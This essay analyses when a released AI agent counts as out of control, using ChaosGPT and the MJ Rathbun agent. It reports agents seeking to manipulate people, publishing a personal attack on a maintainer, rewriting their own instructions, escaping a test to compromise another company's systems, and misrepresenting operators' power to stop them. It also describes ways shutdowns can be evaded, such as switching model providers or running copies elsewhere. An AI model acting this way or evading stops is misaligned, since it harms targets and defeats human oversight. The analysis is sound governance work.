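# Abdication and loss of control: when a deliberately released AI agent counts as out of control

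## Released agents and the question of who controls them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools and accounts. Its operator, the person or organisation that sets it running, can direct it step by step. In a deliberate release, the operator starts the agent on purpose with no plan to direct it. People disagree about whether such an agent is out of control, since nobody is directing it but somebody could still switch it off. The disagreement matters in practice because laws, safety reports and forecasting questions all use phrases like "loss of control", often without defining them.

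### ChaosGPT

An early and well-known case is ChaosGPT. According to Know Your Meme, a YouTube channel of that name posted a video on 5 April 2023 of a program working to destroy humanity. The video drew more than 119,000 views in a week. An anonymous programmer had made ChaosGPT by modifying Auto-GPT, a free program released six days earlier by Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas. Users ran Auto-GPT themselves, and it sent text to OpenAI's language models through a paid connection. The user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals. The model broke the goals into smaller tasks, and the program carried them out. Fox News mistakenly attributed Auto-GPT to OpenAI, which had supplied only the model.

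ChaosGPT's programmer gave it five goals: wiping out humanity, ruling the world, spreading chaos and destruction, controlling people through manipulation, and living forever. According to *ChaosGPT* (2023), a forum post from mid-April, the only human input was those goals, the name and a one-line description of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it ran on GPT-3.5, while users on OpenAI's forum thought it was mostly GPT-4.

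Auto-GPT normally waited after each action for the user, who could approve the next command, approve a fixed number of commands in advance, or quit. ChaosGPT's programmer chose "continuous mode", which runs commands without asking for approval. The instructions for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* advised against this mode, warning that the program might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". They also said that the user could stop the program by pressing Ctrl + C.

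Auto-GPT prints the model's text under headings such as "thoughts", "plan" and "criticism". ChaosGPT's first plan, as Futurism reported from the 25-minute video, was to search for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them and work them into a long-term strategy. The search turned up the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet nuclear device of 1961. ChaosGPT then started a second agent on GPT-3.5 to do further research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. A message telling it to ignore its programming did not change its answer, so ChaosGPT went back to Google. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reported that the total effect on the world was two tweets, posted to an account with 19 followers.

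A second video appeared the following week. In it, the model had ranked its goals by what it could do with the means it had, and manipulation came first. The program answered comments on its tweets and looked up manipulation techniques. Its audience grew quickly, from about 2,600 followers in Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* to 9,778 in the mid-April forum post. Most had probably come for the spectacle. Vice concluded that ChaosGPT could tweet and search but could barely manipulate anyone.

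Twitter then seems to have closed the account. The evidence is a remark in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, where a user was only half surprised that Twitter had banned it but gave no date or reason. Another user in the thread asked how anyone knew that ChaosGPT was still running, and nobody outside the project did.

It is fairly certain that only the programmer and OpenAI could have ended the run. The programmer could have pressed two keys or turned off the computer. OpenAI could have cancelled the programmer's access key, since Auto-GPT had to call the model for every new step. A Twitter ban took away the program's audience but did not stop its searching and planning. Who could stop the program did not depend on the text it produced, which was full of defiance. Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* quotes one tweet that read, "Humans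 are so naive to think that they can stop me".

It is unclear how ChaosGPT's tweets were posted. The video showed tools for web browsing, reading and writing files, talking to other GPT agents, and running code, but no dedicated Twitter tool. The programmer may have added one, or the program may have posted by running code. If the programmer instead pasted the tweets in by hand, they could have vetoed any of them, and ChaosGPT ran with more human involvement than advertised.

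### The parts of an agent and who can switch them off

Apart from its goals, ChaosGPT was an ordinary agent, with the same parts as today's agents. The model reads text and writes the next step. The loop is conventional code that sends the model the goal and the history so far, carries out the action in the reply, adds the result to the history and starts again. Memory is whatever the loop stores between rounds. Auto-GPT kept it in a file on the user's machine by default, but could use an outside database. Tools let the loop take actions such as searching, sending a message or running a script. Credentials are the passwords, keys and payment details that make other people's computers accept those actions.

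OpenClaw, a free agent program that spread quickly in early 2026, has the same parts. For Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a reporter installed the program, chose Anthropic's Claude as the model, and connected it to WhatsApp and Telegram. When given voice memos to transcribe, the agent found and installed transcription software, then transcribed them. Many owners run OpenClaw on a small computer left on day and night. One owner planned to give the agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit.

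Different actors usually control these parts. The operator controls the loop, and a host, who owns the machine or rents out the server, controls the hardware it runs on. A model provider such as OpenAI answers the calls to the model, and a platform such as Twitter controls the account through which the agent reaches other people. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running systems, Perez (2026) identifies this division of control as the central difficulty, because a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another.

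| Party | What it can switch off | What can continue | For ChaosGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The loop, or any single tool or credential | Copies running elsewhere; the effects of past actions | The anonymous programmer |
| Host | The machine under the loop and its local memory | A saved copy, if someone restarts it on another machine | Probably the programmer again |
| Model provider | The model, by refusing the key | The loop, once someone connects it to another model | OpenAI |
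| Platform | The account on that platform | The loop, the model and every other tool | Twitter |

Cutting off access to a model can stop more agents than intended, or fail to stop an agent. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including operators whose agents relied on them. An operator could get around such a cutoff by connecting the agent to another company's model. If the agent runs on a downloaded model on the operator's own hardware, no provider can cut off access.

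In the other episode, the agents escaped rather than being deliberately released. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. So a party can expel an agent without knowing where its loop is running or having any power over that loop.

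Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that human operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects there when necessary. Ctrl + C is crude by that standard. It rightly acts on the loop from outside the model's reasoning, but it does not delete tweets that ChaosGPT has already posted. Because ChaosGPT could run code, the model could also in principle have written a script that kept running after the loop ended, though no report from the time suggests that it did.

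A stop can also be temporary, or result from a limit set in advance. According to later documentation for AutoGPT, the program saves an agent's state when a run ends so that the user can resume it. The documentation also describes a setting that ends a continuous run after a fixed number of steps. A spending cap can stop an agent too. Auto-GPT was expensive to run, and if the operator has capped spending on the agent's API key, the agent stops when it reaches the cap.

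### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question asks whether an event will happen by a certain date. Its author sets a deadline and writes resolution criteria, the rules for settling the question as YES or NO. Forecasters then give probabilities, as on the website Metaculus, or trade on the answer, as on the prediction market Polymarket. At the deadline, or earlier if the event has clearly happened, a resolver (a person or a panel) checks the record against the criteria and declares the result. Some platforms also let the resolver cancel a question that has no fair answer. The resolver is supposed to apply the criteria, not reward whoever had the better general view of the world. But if the criteria leave a word's meaning open, the resolver has to decide it, and forecasters learn that meaning only when the question is resolved.

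That can hurt their results a good deal. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with YES counting as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the question resolves YES, and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it resolves NO. On a market, a YES share bought for 90 cents pays a dollar if the question resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO.

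A forecasting question written in March 2023 could have asked, "Before 1 May 2023, will an AI agent act on the public internet while outside human control?" ChaosGPT searched the web and, by all accounts, tweeted well before that deadline. Forecasters could agree on every fact about ChaosGPT and still not know how to resolve the question.

### Two tests of control

They lack a test of control, and there are two obvious candidates. Under the exercise test, an agent is under control only while someone is actually watching what it does and changing its behavior by instruction, correction or veto. Under the capacity test, an agent is under control as long as a named party would succeed in stopping it if that party decided to.

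On the exercise test, ChaosGPT was out of control almost from the start, so the invented question resolves YES. Continuous mode is designed to remove the user's veto, and the reports describe no correction during a run. The programmer filmed the sessions, and so presumably watched at least some of them, but steering an agent also requires correcting it.

ChaosGPT was never out of control under the capacity test, so the question resolves NO. The programmer and OpenAI could each have ended the run. Nobody is on record as having tried, so the case for this rests on how the program worked, but it is strong. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. Without those abilities, it had very little means of resisting a shutdown.

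Users in the OpenAI forum thread had already raised both ideas without naming them. One user, talking about steering, predicted that people who used Auto-GPT to automate work they did not understand would end up with "a complete loss of control". Another, talking about stopping, thought the matter simple because the whole thing stops when the laptop is off.

Research on the subject has not settled the choice. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. They propose defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that it is always relative to who is in control and at what level. Oddly, ChaosGPT's programmer would count as having control under this definition if their real goal was to attract an audience. The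 definition is useful for asking whether people are still getting what they want, but a resolver deciding whether a particular agent was under control needs a narrower one.

### Delegation, abdication, surrender and loss

Everyday speech has several words for handing something over, and the two tests draw the line between different ones. Suppose an elderly woman gives her nephew a bank card so that he can do her shopping. If she writes the list, reads the statements, and tells him when he has bought the wrong thing, she is delegating, because he does the work and she steers. If after a year she stops writing lists and opening the statements, but could still cancel the card with one call to the bank, she has abdicated, because she has chosen not to steer but can still steer or stop him. If she signs the account over to him, she has surrendered control by deliberately giving up that ability.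 If instead he changes the password and phone number on the account so that the bank no longer accepts her call, she has lost control without choosing to, and she may not find out until she calls.

Delegation counts as control under both tests. Under the exercise test, she loses control when she abdicates by leaving the statements unopened. Under the capacity test, she keeps it until her phone call would fail to block the card, whether she gave that power away or her nephew took it. Even then, whether the card is out of control also depends on whether another named party, such as the bank, could still block it.

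ChaosGPT was a case of abdication, because its programmer gave up approving its actions but could still intervene. Among the better-known agents since, MJ Rathbun also looks like a case of abdication. This coding agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer in early 2026 while its operator gave it little direction. Truth Terminal, a social media agent whose maker has talked of letting it own itself, seems closer to surrender.

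## Control as actual steering

According to the exercise test, an agent is under control during a given period if someone in that period observes what it is doing, decides whether it should do something else, and intervenes in ways that change what it does. An operator who reads every log but never intervenes is not steering the agent, and neither is one who sends new orders each morning without checking what the agent did with the previous day's.

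The length of the period can affect whether someone counts as steering an agent. Suppose an operator reads an agent's output every Sunday and corrects it. She is steering it over the month, but nobody is steering it on any given Wednesday. Whether weekly checks are enough depends on how much the agent can do between them. They probably are enough for an agent that tidies a photo collection, but probably not for one that can publish articles at any hour.

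### The control loop

Observing, deciding and intervening are the steps of what engineers call a control loop. Chin and colleagues call them sensing, decision-making and intervention, and their stock example is a thermostat, which reads a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. The steps repeat, so each round of sensing also measures the effect of the last intervention. Chin and colleagues define control as an ability, so the exercise test is not theirs, but the loop describes well what someone using that ability has to do.

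Each step can fail while the others work. A truck driver with the sun in his eyes cannot see the road. A drunk driver may see an obstacle but not decide to avoid it, and a driver whose brakes have failed can decide to stop but cannot do it. The loop can also run too slowly, like a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. For the operator of an AI agent, sensing means reading its logs or posts, and intervening might mean sending a message, rewriting its instructions or refusing to approve an action.

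A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, bases each command u(t) on the results y(1), ..., y(t−1) that it has measured so far. An open-loop controller fixes its commands u(1), u(2), u(3) and so on in advance, as a toaster does when it heats for two minutes whatever the state of the bread.

The difference grows with time. Suppose a boat leaves harbour one degree off course. If nobody touches the tiller, it will be about a mile off its route after sixty miles. If the skipper checks the position every six miles and steers back to the line, the boat never strays much more than a tenth of a mile. The exercise test requires someone to check and correct the agent in the same way.

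### Commands never sent and commands not carried out

An agent can go uncorrected because nobody tried to correct it or because the correction did not work. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in safety-critical systems such as aircraft, distinguishes these cases. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) models a system as controllers that send commands to a process and receive feedback from it. The analyst identifies when it would be dangerous to withhold a command, send it, send it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The analyst then asks why a controller might do any of those things and, separately, why a command it did send might have no effect.

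The handbook uses the example of a computer that applies an aircraft's brakes on landing. In one scenario, the braking system behaves abnormally and the crew receives a fault warning but does not switch the computer off, because the operating procedures did not include that step. In another, the computer sends the command to brake, but a wiring error keeps it from arriving.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI. In some of its scenarios, people know they should take a system offline but are unwilling to, because revenue or an essential service depends on it or because they have staked their reputations on the project. These people have abdicated. In other scenarios, people send the command and the AI does not comply, for instance because it is pursuing goals that its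 designers did not intend. The people in these scenarios have lost control, at least of that system and for that command.

The exercise test requires an intervention that changes what the agent does. It therefore classifies an agent as out of control both when its operator repeatedly types "stop" to no effect and when its operator has gone on holiday and sends no commands. Telling these cases apart requires the capacity test, which is whether a command would have worked.

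### Instructions given at launch

Operators who never message an agent after launch have usually given it instructions at the start, and there is a reasonable case for counting those instructions as a distant form of control. The handbook counts managers who assign priorities and airlines that issue standard operating procedures as controllers, although neither gives orders minute by minute. It also treats air traffic control as having authority over a pilot even when the pilot disregards an instruction for the safety of the flight, so control does not require obedience.

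However, the handbook says that control typically involves supervision, in which the controller monitors the lower level and steps in when necessary. An airline's procedures work as control partly because the airline gets reports from its flights and can revise the procedures. Launch instructions that nobody follows up are open-loop, and the handbook warns against a controller assuming that its earlier command succeeded when it has no feedback to confirm this. Chin and colleagues similarly think that a one-off action is often insufficient, because the environment keeps changing afterward.

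The sensible reading is that an operator steers while writing the instructions and stops steering once the agent is running and nobody is checking it. If the instructions counted as steering for the whole run, even ChaosGPT would pass the exercise test because of its five goals, and it is hard to think of a released agent that would fail.

A more serious challenge comes from philosophers who doubt that live correction matters much. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which is mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, proposes two conditions that an autonomous system must meet to be under meaningful human control. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who properly understood the system. The tracking condition requires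 that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the humans and the result.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if, had it been false, they would not have believed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require machine behavior to depend on human reasons in the same way. If the relevant reasons told against an action, the system would not take it, and if the reasons changed, so would the behavior. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes this as a shift from classic engineering's focus on the causal link between controller and machine to a focus on how closely the machine's behavior varies with the controller's reasons and goals. An agent that met this condition would be under control in this respect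 even while its operator was asleep.

The same philosophers deny that a human presence is enough for control. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a related point about people who must supervise systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond them. Under the exercise test, a user who clicks "approve" on every request without reading it should not count as steering, because that user has not decided anything.

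Tracking has a practical drawback as a replacement for the exercise test, though, because good behavior is weak evidence of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well on new pictures, but it was relying on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. Similarly, an agent that behaves well for a month may be tracking its operator's reasons, or it may not yet have faced a situation that would show it isn't. The condition also leaves open whose reasons count, which might be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about the relevant norms will disagree about whether a system is tracking.

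### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. The operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh posted the operator's account on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

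By that account, the operator was running a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and rotated between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. They told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. They also told it to schedule reminders for nearly everything and manage them itself, and to keep a blog so that they could follow its work without getting messages from it.

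So the operator did set up a sensor, the blog, but the rest of the loop was mostly missing. The operator described their side of the conversation as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". Typical messages asked what code the agent had fixed or told it to respond however it wanted. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". That answer was an intervention, and probably an effective one, but it reduced the occasions for further intervention by handing back decisions the agent had brought to the operator.

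Meanwhile the agent ran its own closed loop. It read comments on GitHub, which hosts the code, chose and posted a response, then read the replies. The Shamblog's analysis of its GitHub activity found one unbroken stretch of 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours in, on the blog that the operator had set up to monitor the agent. The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand.

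Taking the operator at their word, the exercise test gives a different answer at different points:

| Stage | What the operator did | Exercise test |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Wrote instructions, created accounts, asked for a schedule and a blog | Under control |
| Routine work before the attack | Read some output; sent short replies that mostly handed decisions back | Out of control most of the time |
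| The attack | Did not order or read the post | Out of control |
| After the backlash | Told the agent to act more professionally | Under control, if the message changed anything |
| The rest of the six days after the attack | Left the agent running | Out of control, unless there were corrections nobody has reported |
| Shutdown | Apparently switched the agent off after Shambaugh asked | Under control, for as long as it takes to stop an agent |

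It is hard to establish what the operator told the agent after the backlash. The operator says they wrote only "you should act more professional." A comment from the agent's account mentions guidance to work things out with maintainers and not waste tokens arguing. In both versions, the guidance came after the attack. Shambaugh advises against relying on the agent's comment, which also claimed that the agent had deployed itself. The agent published an apology and attacked nobody else, but it is unclear whether the operator's message influenced either. The original attack stayed online after the apology, which Shambaugh takes as a sign that no operator was present.

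How the run ended also has to be inferred. The agent kept submitting code and blogging in the days after the attack, and the operator never explained why they let it continue. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and then reported that its GitHub account had gone quiet, so the operator probably stopped it.

MJ Rathbun is also a useful test of launch instructions because the operator shared them. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when it was right. "The only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. When a maintainer turned the agent down, nobody was there to decide which instruction took priority. Shambaugh thought the file was remarkably tame, with none of the tricks people normally use to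 make a model misbehave.

These may no longer have been the operator's instructions. The file included an instruction for the agent to revise it over time, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added. Some lines have a human's spelling mistakes, while others read like a model's prose. If the agent wrote the lines that mattered, the instructions had stopped being the operator's before the attack, and nobody had noticed. The agent does no better on the tracking condition, because the operator wanted working bug fixes, and nothing in that aim gave a reason to attack the person reviewing them.

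All of this depends on an anonymous statement. Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human wrote the piece or prompted a chatbot for it. In the explanation he favors, the operator seeded the SOUL.md file, the agent added to it, and the operator monitored the result loosely.

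The evidence for autonomy is fairly good. The agent researched and wrote posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have, and they contained the factual errors typical of a language model. The operator's own statement has spelling errors and a quite different style. But activity at all hours shows only that a program was running. The operator could have taken a few seconds to send it a message at any point in the 59 hours, and there are no logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub. The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, since the sentence sits between two denials, and Shambaugh reads the whole as a denial.

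Under the exercise test, the 75% is roughly the probability that an agent was out of control when it published the attack. In the 20% case somebody was steering, at least if the operator gave the order, and in the 5% case there was no released agent to steer. Assuming there was an agent, the probability rises to 75/95, or about 79%.

Calling the agent out of control does not excuse the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain their tracing condition with the example of a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Someone who gives an agent a publishing account, tells it not to ask questions and stops watching it is in a similar position.

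### The driver who does not touch the wheel

A different driver, who is sober, poses a problem for the exercise test. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced him in *The Problem of Action* (1978). In Carter's retelling, the driver's car is coasting downhill under gravity alone, and he is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never adjust them. Frankfurt concluded that the driver is still guiding the car because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and in a position to do so effectively.

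That seems right, but the exercise test as stated gives the wrong result. The driver observes and decides but never intervenes, so under the test the car would be out of control all the way down the hill. The same problem arises with a thermostat in a room that is already warm enough. Chin and colleagues avoid it by allowing a controller to decide to do nothing, in which case the intervention step is empty and the loop goes back to sensing.

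One could amend the exercise test in the same way, so that an operator who watches an agent and chooses to leave it alone is steering. In the case of MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh guesses that the operator saw the reaction go viral and was too interested in the experiment to shut the agent down. If so, the amended test gives the odd result that the agent was out of control when it published the attack and came back under control during the scandal that followed, although its behavior may hardly have changed. That may be correct, since the operator by then knew what was happening and chose to let it continue. But a resolver would have to find out whether the operator was watching or had forgotten about the agent, and both leave the same record.

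The amendment also makes the exercise test less independent, because including Frankfurt's driver makes the result depend on whether an intervention would succeed. He counts as guiding the car because of what he would do, and could do, if it began to drift. If he had dozed off, or if the steering had locked without his noticing, the car would follow the same path down the hill without his guidance.

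Political theorists have had a version of this argument about power. Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl defined power by what A can do, but he and those who followed him measured it largely by who got their way in actual decisions. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had warned against reducing a power to its exercise, and the political theorist Peter Morriss called this mistake the "exercise fallacy". A bank that has never called in a loan still has the power to do so. Mayr (2023), in *Adaptive abilities*, makes the corresponding claim about control, that what we have the ability to do is under our control and that we are active both when we use the ability and when we refrain from using it.

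The exercise test commits this fallacy if "control" means a power. But "control" can also mean an activity, as in air traffic control, which isn't taking place in an empty tower even if a controller could climb the stairs. Asking whether the activity is taking place is not fallacious. The mistake is to conclude that nobody could have stopped an agent because nobody was steering it. That mistake is easy to make because "out of control" can mean either that nobody was steering the agent or that nobody could have stopped it.

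### Millions of agents working unattended

The drawback of the exercise test is clearest with consumer products. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half, CNA reported. On 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects.

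Nobody seems to have published how closely people watch these agents, and not every account has an agent at work. But much of their appeal is that people can leave them alone. Suppose someone asks an agent to watch air fares overnight and buy a ticket if the price drops below $300, then sleeps for eight hours. During that time nobody observes or corrects the agent, so under the exercise test it is out of control. If only one Muse account in a hundred did something similar on a given night, 100,000 agents would be out of control that night. A forecasting question about whether an AI agent will escape human control would resolve YES every night, so forecasters would learn nothing from it.

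Defenders of the test can accept the large number and argue that it measures something real. An agent's actions do the victim just as much harm when someone could have prevented them. MJ Rathbun's operator apparently could have stopped the agent at any time during the 59 hours and the six days, but the attack still went out. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and hold that only what it will do keeps an entity in control. A heating system that could warm a house in a blizzard still leaves it cold if someone has set the system never to run at full power. An operator who could correct an agent but never will is much like that heating system.

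Frankfurt himself supplied an argument for this side in 1969, nine years before the coasting car. He imagined a person who makes a choice without knowing that someone else is ready to force the same choice if they waver. The person does not waver, so the other never intervenes. *Responsibility and Self Expression* discusses such cases in terms of a fail-safe device that plays no actual role in what the person thinks or does. It concludes that moral responsibility requires only "guidance control", the control shown in what actually happens, and not "regulative control", which includes the power to make things go otherwise. By the same reasoning, an off switch that nobody presses plays no part in explaining what an agent did.

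Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's 1969 example works only if one rejects his 1978 account of action. The example treats an unused readiness to intervene as irrelevant, whereas in the 1978 account a coasting driver guides his car by means of such readiness. Anyone who finds both cases convincing, as many people do, will be torn between the two tests of control.

The other part of the defense is that control tends to decay when nobody uses it, so if nobody steers an agent today, people may be unable to stop it next year. Barrett and colleagues note that organisations grow complacent after a long run without failures, and some writers on AI safety describe a "passive" loss of control when people stop exercising oversight. These are good reasons to worry about an agent like MJ Rathbun, which could publish anything at any hour for as long as its operator was curious enough to keep it running. They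 apply much less to an agent that spent one night watching air fares and bought the right ticket.

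## Control as the capacity to stop the agent

The person who fell asleep while an agent watched air fares could have got up at any point and switched it off. Under the capacity test, that is enough for control. Nobody had to be watching the agent, as long as a named party would have stopped it if they had decided to.

That leaves open how quickly, how reliably and at what expense. With those filled in, the test reads:

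> If party G decided at time t to stop agent A, then with probability at least p, A would stop by time t + d, at a cost of at most c.

The delay d runs from G's decision, not from when the agent does something harmful. So an operator who takes a week to decide and a minute to act passes even if d is only a minute. "Stop" here means that the agent's loop ends and the agent takes no further action, even if the results of its past actions remain.

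### Who could have stopped MJ Rathbun

In the MJ Rathbun case, who counts as having control depends heavily on these variables. If t is the moment the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh went online, d is one hour, c is $1,000 and p is 95%, then of four parties who might have stopped the agent, only the operator counts as having control.

| Party (G) | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
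| Operator | Pass | A d of a few seconds |
| GitHub, the code-hosting platform | Fail | Counting only the agent's activity on GitHub |
| Model providers acting together | Fail | Possibly a lower p and a longer d |
| Shambaugh, the target | Fail | A legal power to compel the operator, and months to use it |

The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that its owner can shut down like any other program, within minutes and at no cost. The agent's account was therefore wrong to argue, in a comment quoted on The Shamblog, that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The comment contrasted the operator with a boss, who can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate. The operator would fail to stop the agent if d were shorter than the time it takes to log in, or if the agent had put a working copy of itself somewhere else, which nobody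 has reported.

GitHub could have suspended the agent's account without knowing who the operator was. That would have cut off the agent's code changes, comments and blog posts, which all went through GitHub. But the agent's loop would have kept running, and the operator could have opened another account or moved the blog. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on GitHub after the attack, so GitHub had not suspended it, though it may have been able to. Stopping an agent may also have drawbacks other than expense. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted the public record to survive.

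The model providers were less able to stop the agent because the operator switched between several of them. Suppose there were three, and each had an 80% chance of finding the right customer and cutting them off within a day. If those chances were independent, the probability that all three succeeded would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Together, the providers would pass the test with p at 50% and d at a day, but fail it with p at 95%. If the operator could also switch to a downloaded model on their own hardware, the providers would probably fail at any reasonable p.

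This agent's operator could stop it, although no central actor can shut down such agents as a population. Shambaugh gave the reasons in his first post on The Shamblog, where he wrote that the agents mix commercial and open models and run on free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

Shambaugh himself could only ask for the agent to be stopped. At first he didn't know who ran it, so he appealed to everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. His later request to the operator, described on The Shamblog, seems to have worked. Even if d were two weeks, long enough to say that he decided to stop the agent and it stopped, this wouldn't show that he had control, because he depended on the operator's willingness to agree. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners and oblige platforms to act. Such rules might give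 someone in his position the capacity to stop an agent, though using it would be slow and expensive.

### The conditional analysis of ability

Philosophers have long argued about conditionals like this one. According to the conditional analysis of ability, a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. David Hume wrote in 1748 that liberty is a power to act or not act as the will determines, and that everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains" has it. G. E. Moore gave the idea its modern form in 1912, arguing that a person could have acted otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to.

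Moore was trying to reconcile free will with determinism, the view that earlier causes settle everything a person does, which seems to imply that nobody could ever have acted otherwise. But even if earlier causes settled what a person chose, it can still be true that they would have acted otherwise if they had chosen to. In the same way, an operator who was never going to press the off switch can still pass the capacity test.

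According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), naturalistically inclined analytic philosophers widely accepted the analysis until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it. In a 1956 lecture, Austin objected with the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. The golfer tried to hole it and failed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. Yet most people would say that he was able to hole it, since a person can have an ability without succeeding every time.

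The probability p accounts for this. An operator whose shutdown command fails once because of a dropped connection may still have had a 99% chance of success. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) similarly treats ability as success in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. For intentional actions, these are the situations in which the person intends to perform the action.

The value of p then depends heavily on which situations are counted. An operator might be able to stop an agent 99 times out of 100 when it is running normally, but perhaps much less often when she is likely to want to, such as after it has started copying itself to other machines. A realistic estimate of p should give most weight to those situations.

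One success also proves little. Mandelkern describes two natural ideas about ability that conflict. One is that anyone who does something must have been able to do it, and the other is that ability requires control, so a fluke does not count. The capacity test follows the second, because an attempt with a 5% chance of working can still work. Shambaugh's request to the operator succeeded, but its odds may have been poor.

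Lehrer's 1968 counterexample is harder to answer. Someone offers him a bowl of candy containing small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, since nothing is wrong with his arm and the bowl is in front of him. But he cannot bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to take one even though the conditional is true of him.

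Repairs to the analysis have tended to reintroduce the problem. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable, but the man with the aversion cannot have the desire. A more recent version requires the attempt to be "practically available" to the person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out, this does not explain why choosing a candy is available to most people but not to him.

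Another response is to separate psychological from non-psychological ability and apply the conditional only to non-psychological ability. That seems right for the capacity test, which then covers the off switch and G's access to it, but not whether G could bear to use it. The drawback is that an agent can count as under control even when everyone who knows the operator is sure that the operator will never stop it.

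### Operators who do not decide

Shambaugh guesses that MJ Rathbun's operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. This fascination is milder than Lehrer's aversion. The operator apparently shut the agent down after Shambaugh asked, which suggests that they could have decided to do so earlier. A closer parallel to Lehrer's case would be a lonely man who has talked to a companion agent every day for three years. The agent is now spending his savings, and each night he opens the settings page but cannot bring himself to press "delete". He passes the capacity test, but it would be cruel to tell him he has the situation under control.

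Operators who profit from an agent can usually decide to stop it, but stopping it may be expensive. Somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story going viral. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders were more likely responsible than the operator. But suppose the operator had held $50,000 of the coin, and the coin would have become worthless once the agent stopped. If lost profit counts as a cost, the operator would fail the test with c at $1,000, and the agent would count as out of control only because its operator was profiting from it.

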